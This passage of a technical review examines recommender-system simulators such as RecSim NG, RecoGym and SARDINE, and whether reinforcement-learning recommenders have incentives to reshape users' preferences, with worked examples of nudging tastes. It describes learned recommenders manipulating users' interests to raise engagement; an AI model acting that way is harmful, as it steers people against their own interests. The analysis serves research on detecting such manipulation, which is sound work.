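so that pure kale adds 1. In a published copy of the notebook, the code subtracts 2(k − ½), so that pure kale takes 1 away. The code also swaps the engagement averages, giving documents with high kaleness the chocolate response. Those two reversals cancel out: a document labelled kale simply behaves like chocolate, and the trade-off between now and later survives. The choice rule, however, is not reversed. Users in the code are still drawn to documents with low kaleness, which are now the ones that keep them satisfied, so their choices no longer pull against their long-term satisfaction as the text intends. Anyone reusing the notebook should check all three lines before drawing conclusions from it.

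### Why the two actions look alike

Mladenov and colleagues built Choc-Kale to show why long-horizon recommenders are hard to train. They focus on the advantage, the gap between the long-run value of the best action and that of the second-best, assuming the recommender acts optimally afterwards. This gap is usually small because a single poor recommendation reduces long-run value only slightly if good ones follow it.

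At the best mix, satisfaction is about 0.70, and chocolate brings 5.6 in immediate engagement, 4.2 more than kale's 1.4. But chocolate also leaves exposure two points lower than kale would, a difference that shrinks by a tenth at each step. This lowers engagement by about 0.42 at the next step and 0.38 at the one after. If later steps are not discounted, the losses add up to 4.2 and cancel the gain almost exactly. The gain arrives at once, while the loss is spread over many steps, and the loss at each step is smaller than the ordinary random variation in engagement.

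Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low, and chocolate when it is high. To choose between them, a recommender must estimate the user's satisfaction from behaviour. Mladenov and colleagues simulated a poor estimate by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to satisfaction, which ranges from 0 to 1, and ran Q-learning ten times. The learned values of chocolate and kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor.

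They also derive a limit on how wrong the learned values can be. If ε measures how much predictive information the recommender loses when it summarises a user's history, and r_max is the largest possible reward, the error is at most

δ = ε × r_max / (1 − γ)².

The learner may pick the wrong action wherever the advantage is smaller than 2δ. Because of the denominator, the limit grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but more data won't remove them, because they come from information the summary leaves out.

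### Repeating actions and charging for switches

The remedy that Mladenov and colleagues propose, advantage amplification, makes the recommender commit to a course of action for longer. In its simplest form, every action lasts for k steps. The learner then compares five chocolate items in a row with five kale items in a row, and the small differences add up. If the advantage A stayed constant over those steps, it would grow to

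A × (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ),

which for five repeats at γ = 0.95 is about 4.5 times the original. The price is that the recommender can't change its mind midway. They prove that this costs at most 2kL / (1 − γ), where L is the most that an action's long-run value can change in one step. When the user changes slowly, L is small and so is the price.

A more flexible method than repeating each action a fixed number of times is to subtract a fictitious penalty from the reward whenever the recommender switches actions. The recommender then repeats an action until the expected benefit of switching exceeds the penalty, so it can still react to a sudden event.

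Using the parameters above, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues trained ten Q-learning policies for each setting on 30,000 steps each, with satisfaction divided into 50 bands, and tested every policy on 100 runs of 1,000 steps. They varied the noise in the satisfaction estimate and tried repeats of three and five and switching penalties of 1, 2 and 3. At γ = 0.99, repetition nearly doubled performance at best. The switching penalty helped less, and policies with too large a penalty did worse than those with none. Ie and colleagues, who summarise the study in the RecSim paper, report that repetition brought policies almost to the level they reach when satisfaction is fully visible.

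Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues conjecture that repetition did better because it also improves the training data. The model's arithmetic supports this. During training, the recommender explores by acting at random. If it makes a new choice at every step, the effects of chocolate and kale largely offset each other, and satisfaction mostly stays between about 0.36 and 0.64. If it repeats each random choice five times, satisfaction typically reaches about 0.22 or 0.78 at the end of a run. A learner that explores one step at a time therefore rarely encounters very satisfied or very dissatisfied users, and has little chance to learn the value of either state.

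A second experiment let items take any kaleness from 0 to 1. At each step the simulator drew seven items clustered around the last one consumed, and the recommender nudged the user towards one of five target levels. Repetition helped by a similar amount. In this version, a run of chocolate makes more chocolate available. The user's choices depend only on the items drawn and the recommender's target, so the change is in the supply, though in a log of consumption it could look like a growing taste for chocolate.

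### An incentive that the learner misses

In Choc-Kale, the reward for thinking ahead is large, and the designers know which behavior earns it. Ordinary Q-learning still failed to collect much of that reward once the satisfaction estimate became noisy. The same could happen with an incentive to change preferences, if those preferences move slowly and the recommender can estimate them only roughly. A trained recommender may therefore leave its users' tastes alone because it couldn't detect that changing them would earn more reward.

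Learning is probably harder on real platforms than in this model. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a policy's effect on a user's hidden state can unfold over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 steps away is discounted to almost zero, so it has practically no effect on what the recommender learns. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, describe a similar difficulty at Google, where the link between a single recommendation and a user's later return to the platform is weak and noisy.

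Scores from RecSim's own satisfaction environment show how hard such results can be to interpret. Anyscale's *Biggest takeaways from our RL tutorial* reports average session rewards of 1,158 for random recommendations, 1,162 for bandits, which learn only from immediate reward, and 1,173 for SlateQ. The bandits always picked the most immediately engaging item, and SlateQ stopped doing so, which suggests that it had learned something about satisfaction. But it scored only 1.3 per cent more than random choice, and the reported averages include no measure of spread. In the worked example, always showing chocolate earns about a quarter as much as choosing at random. Anyscale's scores are nearly equal, which suggests that satisfaction affected reward much less in that configuration, but SlateQ could also have got the same score by missing most of a larger possible gain.

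Better training methods would help learners find more of the incentives that exist, including any incentive to manipulate users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) cites advantage amplification as a reason to think that recommenders can overcome the difficulty of long horizons. Repeating an action helps a learner detect that kale slowly builds satisfaction, and it would help just as much in detecting that repeatedly recommending one topic slowly builds a taste for it.

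## What did RecSim NG add to the modelling of hidden user state?

The Choc-Kale experiments imitated a poor estimate of satisfaction by adding random noise to the true value. RecSim NG, which Google released in 2021 as the successor to RecSim, has tools for estimating a user's hidden state from what the user does. It can also simulate populations of users and content providers who affect one another. Recommendations can change users' interests, but only under a rule that the researcher writes. Two of the three case studies in the original paper keep interests fixed.

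### A simulation as a probability distribution

Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, treat a simulation as a probabilistic program. Such a program makes random draws, as any simulator does, but it can also calculate how probable a given set of draws was. The state of the simulated world consists of many variables, such as interests, slates and choices. Each has a conditional distribution, a rule that gives the probability of its next value from the values of certain other variables, its "parents". Multiplying these rules gives the probability of moving from one state of the world to the next:

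T(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) = Πᵢ Tᵢ(sₜⁱ | parents at step t, parents at step t − 1)

Recommendations can affect a user's interests only if the list of parents for those interests includes the slate or the user's choice. Even then, they may have no effect, because the code can ignore a listed parent.

In RecSim NG, an "entity" describes a whole population, so researchers don't have to write a rule for each user. Its "behaviours" are functions that set the users' starting state, produce their responses and update their state. A "story" connects the entities, for example by passing the recommender's slate to the users and their responses to the function that updates their state. A researcher can swap in a different user model without rewriting the story. TensorFlow runs the whole population at once, on specialised chips if they are available.

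### One user, forwards and backwards

In the paper's example, a user's interests are a point S in a space of several dimensions. Each item is a point F in the same space and has a quality q between −1 and 1. The user must pick one item from the slate, with a probability proportional to exp(−‖F − S‖), so closer items are more likely. The user's interests then move:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + λq(F − Sₜ₋₁) + noise

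The sensitivity λ sets how easily the user changes. Good items pull the user's interests towards them, and bad items push them away.

Suppose the space has one dimension, with rock at 0 and jazz at 1, and there is no noise. Every slate offers one track of each, and hearing a jazz track closes half the gap between the user and jazz (λq = 0.5). A rock fan at 0 picks jazz 27 per cent of the time. One jazz track moves them to 0.5, where they are equally likely to pick either. A second moves them to 0.75, where they pick jazz 62 per cent of the time. A jazz fan at 1 picks jazz 73 per cent of the time at every step.

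Running the model backwards means inferring a user's initial interests from their choices. Suppose the log shows three jazz tracks in a row, and the user was equally likely to start as a rock fan or a jazz fan. A rock fan produces this log with probability 0.269 × 0.5 × 0.622 ≈ 0.084, and a jazz fan with probability 0.731³ ≈ 0.391. The probability that the user started as a jazz fan is 0.391 / (0.391 + 0.084), or about 82 per cent. If the model held interests fixed (λ = 0), the same choices would raise that to 95 per cent, so it would misclassify some users who came to like jazz as having liked it from the start.

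Most models have too many possible hidden states to list in this way. If only the parameters are unknown, TensorFlow can calculate how the probability of the log changes with each parameter, and adjust the parameters to make the log more probable. If part of the user's state is also hidden, Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible values for it, moving in small steps that favour values under which the log is more probable. Variational methods instead fit a simpler distribution to the plausible values. Mladenov and Hsu call this running a simulator "in reverse", and suggest using the inferred state to assess the quality of people's experience.

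### Recovering a hidden sensitivity

The paper's second case study tests this kind of inference on users whose interests are fixed but whose satisfaction changes. The RecSim Authors' *RecSim NG Dealing With Uncertainty* (2021), an official tutorial, works through a small version with this update:

new satisfaction = α × old satisfaction + improvement in the slate + noise

The improvement is how much closer the slate's best item is to the user's interests than the previous slate's best item was. Satisfaction therefore depends on items the user sees but doesn't pick, a dependence that SlateQ's assumptions rule out. The paper describes satisfaction as rising and falling with the trend in quality. In the tutorial's code, however, it also decays when the slates stay equally good, falling from 5 to about 1.6 in five steps at α = 0.8.

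Satisfaction raises the appeal of every item by the same amount, compared with picking nothing. If offered two items, at distances of 0.5 and 1, a user with a satisfaction of 5 picks one of them 98 per cent of the time, and a user with a satisfaction of 1 does so 49 per cent of the time. Both users are 1.65 times as likely to pick the closer item as the farther one. As in Choc-Kale, satisfaction changes how much users respond, but not which item they prefer.

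The tutorial simulates five users for six steps with α set to 0.8, then estimates each user's α from the record. The log-probability of the record is −38 under the true values and −223,204 under the random starting guesses. The gap is so large because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. If satisfaction goes from 5 to 4 while the slates stay equally good, a guess of α = 0.5 predicts 2.5, which is 150 standard deviations from the true value. After about 100 adjustments, four of the five estimates are within 0.003 of 0.8, and the fifth has reached 0.77.

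The tutorial then hides the users' interests as well. The program alternates between drawing plausible interests by Monte Carlo and adjusting α to fit them, a procedure called expectation-maximisation. This time the estimates ended between 0.75 and 0.83.

These results show that the method works under favourable conditions. The fitted model had the same structure as the one that generated the data, the recommender chose its slates at random, and the program had access to each user's satisfaction throughout. Real platforms rarely offer any of these advantages. The test also doesn't cover changing tastes, because the users' interests stayed fixed.

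Researchers can also get wrong probabilities without noticing. Every random draw has to go through Edward2, the probabilistic programming language that RecSim NG uses. When the tutorial replaces Edward2's draws with TensorFlow's ordinary ones, the simulation still runs correctly, but every log-probability is 0, as if each outcome had been certain.

### Nudging users towards better topics

In the first case study, the recommender can raise long-run engagement by changing users' interests. The users resemble the example user, with interests in 20 dimensions, and pick at most one item from a slate of two. High-quality items bring more engagement, and some topics have better items than others. Mladenov and colleagues explain that, to raise long-run engagement, the recommender will tend to show items from high-quality topics and so gradually nudge users' interests towards them. This lowers engagement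 in the short term if users don't yet like those topics, as showing topic B did in the two-topic example.

The recommender can't see users' interests, so it learns to estimate each user's state from the last 15 items they consumed. Mladenov and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a method that makes slates more likely if high total engagement followed them. Each training round simulated 1,000 users for 100 steps. Total consumption time, averaged over 20 runs, rose during training. Like the SlateQ paper, theirs doesn't report what happened to the users' interests, so the source of the gain is unclear.

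These users are much easier to interest in a topic they don't already like than the SlateQ ones, because the direction their interests move depends only on an item's quality, not on whether they already like its topic. If λq is 0.1, ten good items close about 65 per cent of the gap between a user and a topic, however far away the user started. Ten bad items with a λq of −0.1 make the gap 2.6 times as wide. The recommender still has to get the user to pick the items, which is harder when the topic is far from the user's interests.

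### Providers who respond to demand

In the third case study, users affect one another through the catalogue they share, unlike users in the original RecSim. Each provider makes items close to its own point in the space of interests, and makes more of them when users have recently consumed more of its items.

A myopic recommender always shows the items closest to each user's interests. This can create a feedback loop in which providers who do well early make more items and attract still more consumption, while the others make fewer. No provider leaves, but users with less common tastes may find fewer and fewer items that suit them. The alternative recommender boosts providers with below-average engagement, up to a cap.

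Mladenov and colleagues simulated 2,000 users, 80 providers and 400 items per period for 300 periods, and averaged the results of 40 runs. Users' total utility measures how well the items they consumed matched their interests. It was 130.77 under the myopic recommender and 161.34, or 23 per cent higher, with a boost cap of 1.2. Higher caps reduced utility because users received items too far from their interests.

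Users' interests are fixed in this model, so the recommender achieved the whole gain without changing what anyone wanted. The myopic recommender could likewise narrow what people consume by narrowing what is available, and an experimenter who inferred preferences from consumption might mistake this for an induced preference shift. To estimate one user's natural preference shift, an experimenter also has to simulate the whole population again. Switching only that user to a random recommender isn't enough, because users share a catalogue and everyone else's consumption still determines what providers make.

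### What the researcher has to write

The library that Mladenov and colleagues describe has ready-made choice models, including the multinomial logit and the cascade. It also has standard recommendation algorithms, tools for estimating hidden state, and several kinds of user state. A state can stay fixed, switch among a set of conditions, move through a space in response to an input, or change according to a neural network. The first release did not include all of these parts.

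In RecSim NG, the researcher supplies the psychological theory of how recommendations affect preferences. In the example user, a ready-made component scales an input by λ and adds it, with noise, to the user's interests, but the researcher writes the input itself, q(F − S). Without q, users would come to like whatever they consume, good or bad. If the sign were reversed, they would tire of good items. All three versions would run equally well, and the paper gives no data from real people to favour any of them. Like the original RecSim, the library is mainly meant to isolate particular phenomena rather than match reality.

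### Simulated newcomers to YouTube Music

Google later used the platform to build user models from real data. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) studied the screen on which new YouTube Music users choose artists they like. Live tests of this screen are risky because they can spoil a user's first experience, which can't be repeated. With RecSim NG, the researchers trained one neural network to generate musical tastes and another to predict, artist by artist, whether a person with those tastes would select the artist and whether they would carry on. They then connected these simulated people to YouTube Music's production system.

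The first test used a new policy that favoured artists people were likely to select. The user models had been trained only on data collected under the old policy.

| Test of the new policy | Users | Change in artists selected (95% interval) | Change in artists shown (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
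| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch results than the live experiment did, although the live experiment's intervals were wide enough to include all of these values. Hsu and colleagues also used simulation to pick the best of three further models. That model then raised the selection rate by 2.06 per cent in a live test and went into production. In a harder test, the simulation ranked three settings of another policy in the same order as a large live test did for artists selected, but not for artists shown. This is weak evidence, because the intervals overlapped heavily and a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

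These simulated people have fixed musical tastes. Hsu and colleagues infer the tastes from the artists each person played most in their first weeks on the service, when the recommender was already influencing what they played. They acknowledge this influence and expect it to weaken over time as people search and explore. But if the recommender created a taste during those weeks, the model would represent it as one the person had when they arrived. They also warn that their approach can't guarantee good predictions for policies very different from the ones behind the training data, and a policy designed to change people's tastes could well be that different.

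The public code has not been updated alongside this work. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to 26 April 2022, a day after the release of version 0.1.2, which is still labelled as an alpha. In 2025, it recorded 37 downloads in a month. According to its PyPI page, *RecSim NG*, the package is not an officially supported Google product. It also doesn't require specific versions of TensorFlow and Edward2, so a new installation may fetch versions that its developers never tested.

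### RecSim NG and the five conditions

Only the first case study meets the first four conditions for a visible manipulation incentive. Its users have lasting interests, recommendations change those interests, the changed interests affect engagement, and the recommender optimises over 100 steps. In the other two case studies and the YouTube Music work, recommendations can't change what users want, so even a perfect optimiser would gain nothing by trying to change those wants.

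The fifth condition, reading users' preferences and comparing them with a baseline, would take little extra work. To calculate probabilities, RecSim NG must have access to every random variable, including those hidden from the recommender, so an experimenter can record each user's interests at every step. Mladenov and colleagues also point out that it is easy to shorten the recommender's horizon, or to vary how fast interests change or stop them changing at all. They suggest varying the speed to study how much history a recommender needs, but retraining the recommender with λ set to 0 would also be Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for manipulation. Interests and satisfaction are separate variables in RecSim NG, so the experimenter could freeze only the interests, as the test requires.

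## Do recommendations change the user in RecoGym, SARDINE and Virtual Taobao?

RecSim NG lets the researcher decide whether recommendations change a user's interests, while RecoGym and SARDINE have that choice built in. Recommendations can't change what a standard RecoGym user wants, but in four of SARDINE's nine ready-made environments, every click shifts the user's interests a little. Virtual Taobao's simulated customers were trained on records from a real shop, and their responses alone don't show whether their tastes change.

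### One shopper in RecoGym

*RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018), from the advertising company Criteo, simulates people who see ads for an online shop. It divides a shopper's time into "organic" sessions, in which the shopper browses the shop without recommendations, and "bandit" sessions, in which the shopper visits other websites and the recommender shows ads there for the shop's products, one at a time.

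In the paper's example, a shopper views products 104, 52 and 71 and then leaves the shop. The recommender advertises product 42, which the shopper ignores, and then product 52, which the shopper clicks. The click takes them back to the shop, and a new organic session starts with product 52. The recommender earns a reward for each click. When the shopper finishes for the day, the simulator draws a new shopper at random.

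Each shopper has a list of hidden interests, ω, and each product has two lists of numbers to match against it, one for browsing and one for ads. The two can differ because people may often look at a product yet rarely click an ad for it. Sakhi, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *BLOB*, write out a model with this structure for a recommender that they tested on RecoGym. The probability of viewing a product in the shop follows the same exponential rule as in RecSim. The probability of clicking an ad for product a is

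P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βₐ · ω + bₐ))),

where βₐ · ω measures how well the ad matches the shopper's interests and bₐ is the product's general appeal as an ad. Suppose a shopper's interest is 2 in phones and 0 in rice, each ad has a weight of 1 on its own topic, and b is −4 for both. The shopper clicks the phone ad 12 per cent of the time and the rice ad 1.8 per cent of the time. If ω stays the same, the hundredth rice ad has the same 1.8 per cent chance as the first.

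RecoGym is well suited to testing whether browsing data can predict the success of ads. In *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019) trained six recommenders on the browsing of 2,000 simulated shoppers. They ranked the recommenders once by how well each predicted a missing page view and once by the clicks each earned in a simulated live test. The two rankings were very different. Estimates from a reweighted log of ad clicks came much closer to the simulated live result.

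### Does a RecoGym shopper ever change?

Descriptions of RecoGym conflict on whether the user's state changes. In the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues say that RecoGym allows no transitions in the user's state. Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde (2020) also call the state constant in the standard version, in *From Clicks to Conversions*. But a year earlier Vasile and Rohde, who helped write RecoGym, had written with Jeunen that it simulates interests that change over time.

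Both descriptions can be right if the interests drift by themselves. RecoGym's sigma_omega setting appears to control the size of a random drift in ω. *Latent Variable Session-Based Recommendation* (Bonner and Rohde, 2019) sets it to 0 to get a static user, while a public notebook, *Running recogym for offline simulation and evaluation*, sets it to 0.05. If every step adds an independent random shift of that size, a hundred steps typically move each interest by about 0.5. That is substantial, since interests differ between shoppers by about 1 in the model that Sakhi and colleagues use. But the drift is exogenous, meaning it is the same whichever ads the recommender shows. A recommender can earn more by tracking the drift, but it cannot steer it.

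The 2018 paper also mentions a setting for how past exposure to ads affects the click rate, so that shoppers can tire of an ad they have seen too often. With that setting on, recommendations would affect later responses through fatigue, without changing the shopper's taste. Chagniot and colleagues say that the reward in the earlier version of the platform doesn't depend on past recommendations. If ads appear to affect later clicks in RecoGym, the fatigue setting is therefore the first thing to check.

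Standard RecoGym can't reveal a manipulation incentive, because it contains none. It could still serve as a control. If a proposed measure of manipulation gives a positive result on RecoGym shoppers, the measure is wrong. (RECGym, a recommender environment in the SCOPE-RL software library, is a different program despite the name, and there the recommender's actions do change preferences.)

### Clicks that change what people buy

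Chagniot and colleagues extended RecoGym so that ads can change shoppers. They gave each shopper a second list of interests, δ, which governs purchases and starts out equal to ω. After a click on an ad for product a, the shopper's purchase interests move towards that product's own vector, Λₐ:

δ ← (1 − κ)δ + κΛₐ

Here κ, between 0 and 1, sets how impressionable the shopper is. The probability of a sale increases with δ · Λₐ.

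If κ is 0.2 and a shopper starts with an interest of 1 in tents and 0 in kayaks, three clicks on kayak ads bring the two interests to 0.51 and 0.49. A fourth brings them to 0.41 and 0.59, and the shopper is now more likely to buy the kayak than the tent. The update that causes this induced preference shift changes δ but not ω, which governs browsing and clicks. A recommender rewarded for clicks therefore gains nothing from the shift, while one rewarded for sales may gain a lot.

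Chagniot and colleagues say that clicks make a sale more likely, but their formula doesn't guarantee it. The update pulls the shopper towards a fixed point, so a shopper already past it moves back. For example, a kayak enthusiast with an interest of 2 drops to 1.8 after clicking an ad for a kayak whose vector has a weight of 1. The paper is a short outline and leaves its supporting experiments to a later paper, so it doesn't establish how far a trained recommender would exploit the shift.

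### How SARDINE builds a user

*SARDINE* (2024) was a later attempt to build a simulator in which recommenders do better by planning ahead. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, mainly at Naver Labs Europe and the University of Amsterdam, describe users and items by their weights on ten topics. The simulator picks two or three topics at random for each item and three to five for each user, gives them random weights, and scales each vector of weights to length 1. An item's relevance to a user is the dot product of their vectors, which is 0 if they share no topics and 1 if the vectors are identical.

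The user looks down the slate and can click several items. The probability of a click on an item at position r is

P(click) = 0.85ʳ⁻¹ × 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(relevance − 0.65))).

In most of the environments λ is 100, so the chance of a click rises sharply with relevance. At the top of the slate, the user clicks an item with a relevance of 0.60 less than 1 per cent of the time, and one with a relevance of 0.70 more than 99 per cent of the time. An item in tenth place is about a quarter as likely to get a click as the same item in first place.

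Two mechanisms can then change the user. The first is boredom. If too many of the items clicked in the last five steps have the same main topic, the user loses interest for five steps and then recovers completely. Deffayet and colleagues wrote one version in which the user loses interest only in the overused topic, and another, used in their experiments, in which the user loses interest in everything and stops clicking. They say boredom starts when a topic occurs more than five times, which is impossible within five steps with one item per step, but their results suggest that five clicks are enough.

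The second mechanism is the influence of clicked items:

new interests = 0.95 × old interests + 0.05 × average of the clicked items

Items that the user sees but doesn't click have no effect on the user's interests. A single click changes those interests only slightly, but the change lasts. After 14 steps with clicks, clicked items account for more than half of the weight in the user's interests. After 50 such steps, the user's initial interests account for only 8 per cent.

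SARDINE represents boredom by setting the user's interests to zero in the same list that the influence mechanism updates. The interests return five steps later, so an experimenter who reads the list while the user is bored could mistake this temporary loss for the shift they want to measure.

### Leading a SARDINE user to a new topic

Because users click only items that already match them well, a recommender can't simply show an unfamiliar topic until the user comes to like it. It has to go through items that combine the new topic with a familiar one. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.8 on cooking and none on politics. A target item has weights of 0.70 on cooking and 0.71 on politics, so its relevance is 0.56 and the user practically never clicks it. A bridging item, with 0.90 on cooking and 0.44 on politics, has a relevance of 0.72, and the user nearly always clicks it. If we set boredom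 aside, the update rule gives these results:

| Clicks on the bridging item | Relevance of the target item | Chance of a click on the target item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.68 | 92% |

So a SARDINE recommender can greatly change what users want. It is less obvious whether doing so increases engagement. No topic brings more engagement than any other, so there is no simple incentive like the one in the two-topic example, where users who liked B were worth more.

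The click formula may create a different incentive, because users with narrow interests are easier to please. For a user whose interests are spread evenly over five topics, an item spread evenly over two of them has a relevance of 0.63 and a 15 per cent chance of a click at the top of the slate. For a user with only three topics, including those two, its relevance would be 0.82 and a click would be almost certain. Five clicks on an item spread evenly over those three topics would bring the first user closer to the second and raise the two-topic item's chance of a click to 92 per cent. A long-horizon recommender could therefore gain clicks by narrowing people's interests, although the boredom penalty for repetition works against this.

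### What the SARDINE experiments measured

Deffayet and colleagues compared several learning methods with a "greedy oracle", a recommender that can see the user's true interests and always shows the best immediate match. When users never change and see one item at a time, the oracle gets a click at all 100 steps. With boredom and influence switched on, it gets about 50, because the user keeps clicking until boredom sets in and then stops clicking for an equally long time. SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning method, reached nearly 70 clicks after only 50,000 training steps, and its users spent far fewer steps bored.

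That gain over the myopic policy could come from avoiding boredom, from reshaping interests, or from both. Two of the environments with slates of ten items help to separate these effects, because users can get bored in both but recommendations influence their interests in only one. SAC beat the oracle in both, and the overall pattern was similar, which suggests that most of its advantage came from managing boredom. This comparison is close to the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, because the environment without influence keeps preferences fixed and leaves the rest of the user's behaviour intact.

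The SARDINE experiments don't show that a better learner would leave users' interests unchanged. All the learning methods used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward 14 steps away counted for about 4 per cent of an immediate one. Clicked items take roughly 14 steps to make up half of a user's interests. Boredom lasts five steps, and a reward at that distance still counts for 33 per cent. The recommenders therefore had a strong incentive to learn about boredom and very little to learn about slow changes in taste. Deffayet and colleagues assessed them by clicks and by steps spent bored, neither of which measures how far a user's interests moved.

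The influence mechanism did hurt one of the other methods, HAC, which trains partly on predicting immediate clicks. HAC beat the oracle without influence but fell behind it with influence. Deffayet and colleagues suggest that the drift in interests may have made clicks harder to predict. So a drop in performance can be the only visible sign that users are changing, even when the recommender doesn't use the change.

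The harder environments hide the user's interests from the recommender, which sees only the slates, the clicks and the recently clicked topics. In these environments, SAC failed to beat the oracle with λ at 100 but beat it with λ at 5, where clicks are much less predictable. In the most uncertain version, with λ at 2, random recommendations did better than the oracle's precise ones, partly because variety prevents boredom. By the click formula, a user in that version clicks a top item that matches none of their interests 21 per cent of the time. A recommender could move such a user towards any topic without a bridge, so click uncertainty affects how easily a SARDINE user can be led as well as how hard their interests are to infer.

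SARDINE has no exogenous drift, which Deffayet and colleagues leave to future work. The natural preference shift under a random recommender therefore comes entirely from the recommendations the user clicks.

### Customers learned from a shop's records

*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum et al., 2021) distinguishes two uses of simulation. A researcher can invent users and check whether a learning method works out how they behave, much as a programmer tests software. Or the researcher can fit the simulated users to real records and directly deploy the recommender that does best with them. RecoGym and SARDINE are examples of the first use, and Virtual Taobao is closer to the second.

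Virtual Taobao simulates customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another is trained to tell them from real records, so that both improve. One component, GAN-SD, generates the customers. Another, MAIL (multi-agent adversarial imitation learning), learns how they behave by imitating recorded interactions. It is called "multi-agent" because it learns the platform's behavior as well as the customers'.

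At each step, the recommender receives a customer's state and returns an action, and the learned network produces the customer's response. According to Deffayet and colleagues, the state and action are both lists of continuous numbers, and the simulator no longer contains identifiable items. They describe the customers' responses as a black box that researchers can't adjust. The simulator includes uncertainty about when customers leave, and it rewards recommenders that plan several steps ahead.

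If a recommender does better when it plans ahead, that is one of the signs of an incentive to manipulate, but planning might also help it keep a customer from leaving or learn more about them. In SARDINE, an experimenter could separate these causes by switching off the influence of clicked items on the user. Virtual Taobao has no single number for how much a customer likes a kind of product, so an experimenter can't switch off that influence or compare a customer's tastes before and after recommendations.

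Virtual Taobao's developers also tested policies trained in the simulator on the live site. Such a test is good evidence about whether a policy sells more to real customers, but a rise in sales could equally come from serving existing tastes better or from creating new ones. The YouTube test of SlateQ had the same ambiguity.

RL4RS, another shopping simulator, learns from real purchase data and recommends slates, either once per customer or several times in a row. Its reward comes from a learned model that predicts purchases from the sequence so far. Deffayet and colleagues report that its developers got better results when they chose items with later ones in mind than when they picked the best item each time. This might mean that earlier recommendations affect later purchases, though not necessarily by changing the customer's taste. A customer who has just bought a phone may simply want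 a case for it, and the learned model would reward that sequence in the same way as one caused by a change in taste. As with Virtual Taobao, researchers can hardly adjust the model to test which explanation is right.

### Getting to know a user, or changing one

A simulator learned from logs usually responds differently to different histories. If a simulated customer has clicked on five tents, the next tent gets a higher click probability. This can happen even when the customer's taste for tents never changed, because the earlier clicks give the model more information about that taste. The higher probability therefore doesn't show that exposure made the taste grow.

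Bonner and Rohde give two reasons why a recommender's picture of a user may change. The user's interests can change, as when someone stops looking for a product after buying it, or the recommender can learn more about the same interests as the user does more. In their example of a shop with seven products, the estimate of a user's interest in phones is weak and uncertain after one phone view, but strong and confident after 21. The model assumes that each user's interests are fixed.

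In some cases the two explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Suppose a shop keeps showing tents to a visitor. The first type of visitor has a fixed probability of clicking, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After s clicks in n showings, the best prediction for the next showing is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one click and reaches 3/4 after two. Only the estimate has changed.

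The second type of visitor does change. This visitor acts as if drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball marked "click" and one marked "skip". After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same kind, so every click makes the next more likely and every skip makes it less likely. After s clicks in n showings, s + 1 of the n + 2 balls are marked "click", so the probability of a click is (s + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as for the first type. Any given log therefore has the same probability for both types of visitor. For example, three clicks in a row have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

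A log of free choices can't show the difference, which would appear only if someone put an extra "click" ball in the urn, for instance by lending the visitor a tent they hadn't chosen. If that experience worked like a click, the second visitor would become keener and the first would stay the same.

Other kinds of change are easier to detect. If seeing tents makes people more interested in them on average, then showing tents to a random group should raise its average click rate from one showing to the next. If tastes were fixed, the average would stay level even as the estimates for individuals diverged. But this comparison requires random showings, and in most logs the old recommender chose what each person saw.

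That choice can make a learned simulator show manipulation where there is none. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are campers, who click on tents 80 per cent of the time, and the rest click 20 per cent of the time. The old recommender soon stopped showing tents to people who ignored them, so nearly everyone with ten showings in the log is a camper. A simulator that predicts clicks from the number of showings will learn that people click 80 per cent of the time after ten. A long-horizon recommender trained on it will show tents to everybody, because the simulated non-campers will also click 80 per cent of the time after ten showings, although real ones would still click 20 per cent of the time.

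The opposite error is just as possible. The model may treat a taste that the old recommender created as one that customers had all along, as with the simulated newcomers to YouTube Music. Recommendations would then have no effect on tastes in the simulator, although they changed tastes in the real shop. Both errors are also possible in any simulator that learns its users' responses from logs, including KuaiSim, and in any attempt to learn from such data how preferences change.

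Making the simulated logs more realistic doesn't solve the problem. Aouali and colleagues ask how to tell whether a simulator fitted to data is good enough, and suggest that posterior predictive tests may help. These tests generate new data from the fitted model and check whether it resembles the real data. They can't distinguish the visitor with a fixed taste from the visitor with the urn, because both generate the same data.

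## How do simulators model users who leave and come back?

In RecSim, a user who has used up their time budget does not return, and the next session starts with a new user. KuaiSim, a simulator built from the logs of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, brings the same user back after one to ten days, so researchers can use it to train recommenders for retention. KuaiSim's users come back sooner when they respond more to what they see, so training for retention instead of clicks would still reward a recommender that gets more clicks by changing people's tastes.

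### Why retention is hard to credit

Platforms care about retention because it determines how many people use the app each day. Retention arguably matters for users too. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* that addictive content may get many clicks at first and then quickly lose its appeal, which a fall in return visits would reveal.

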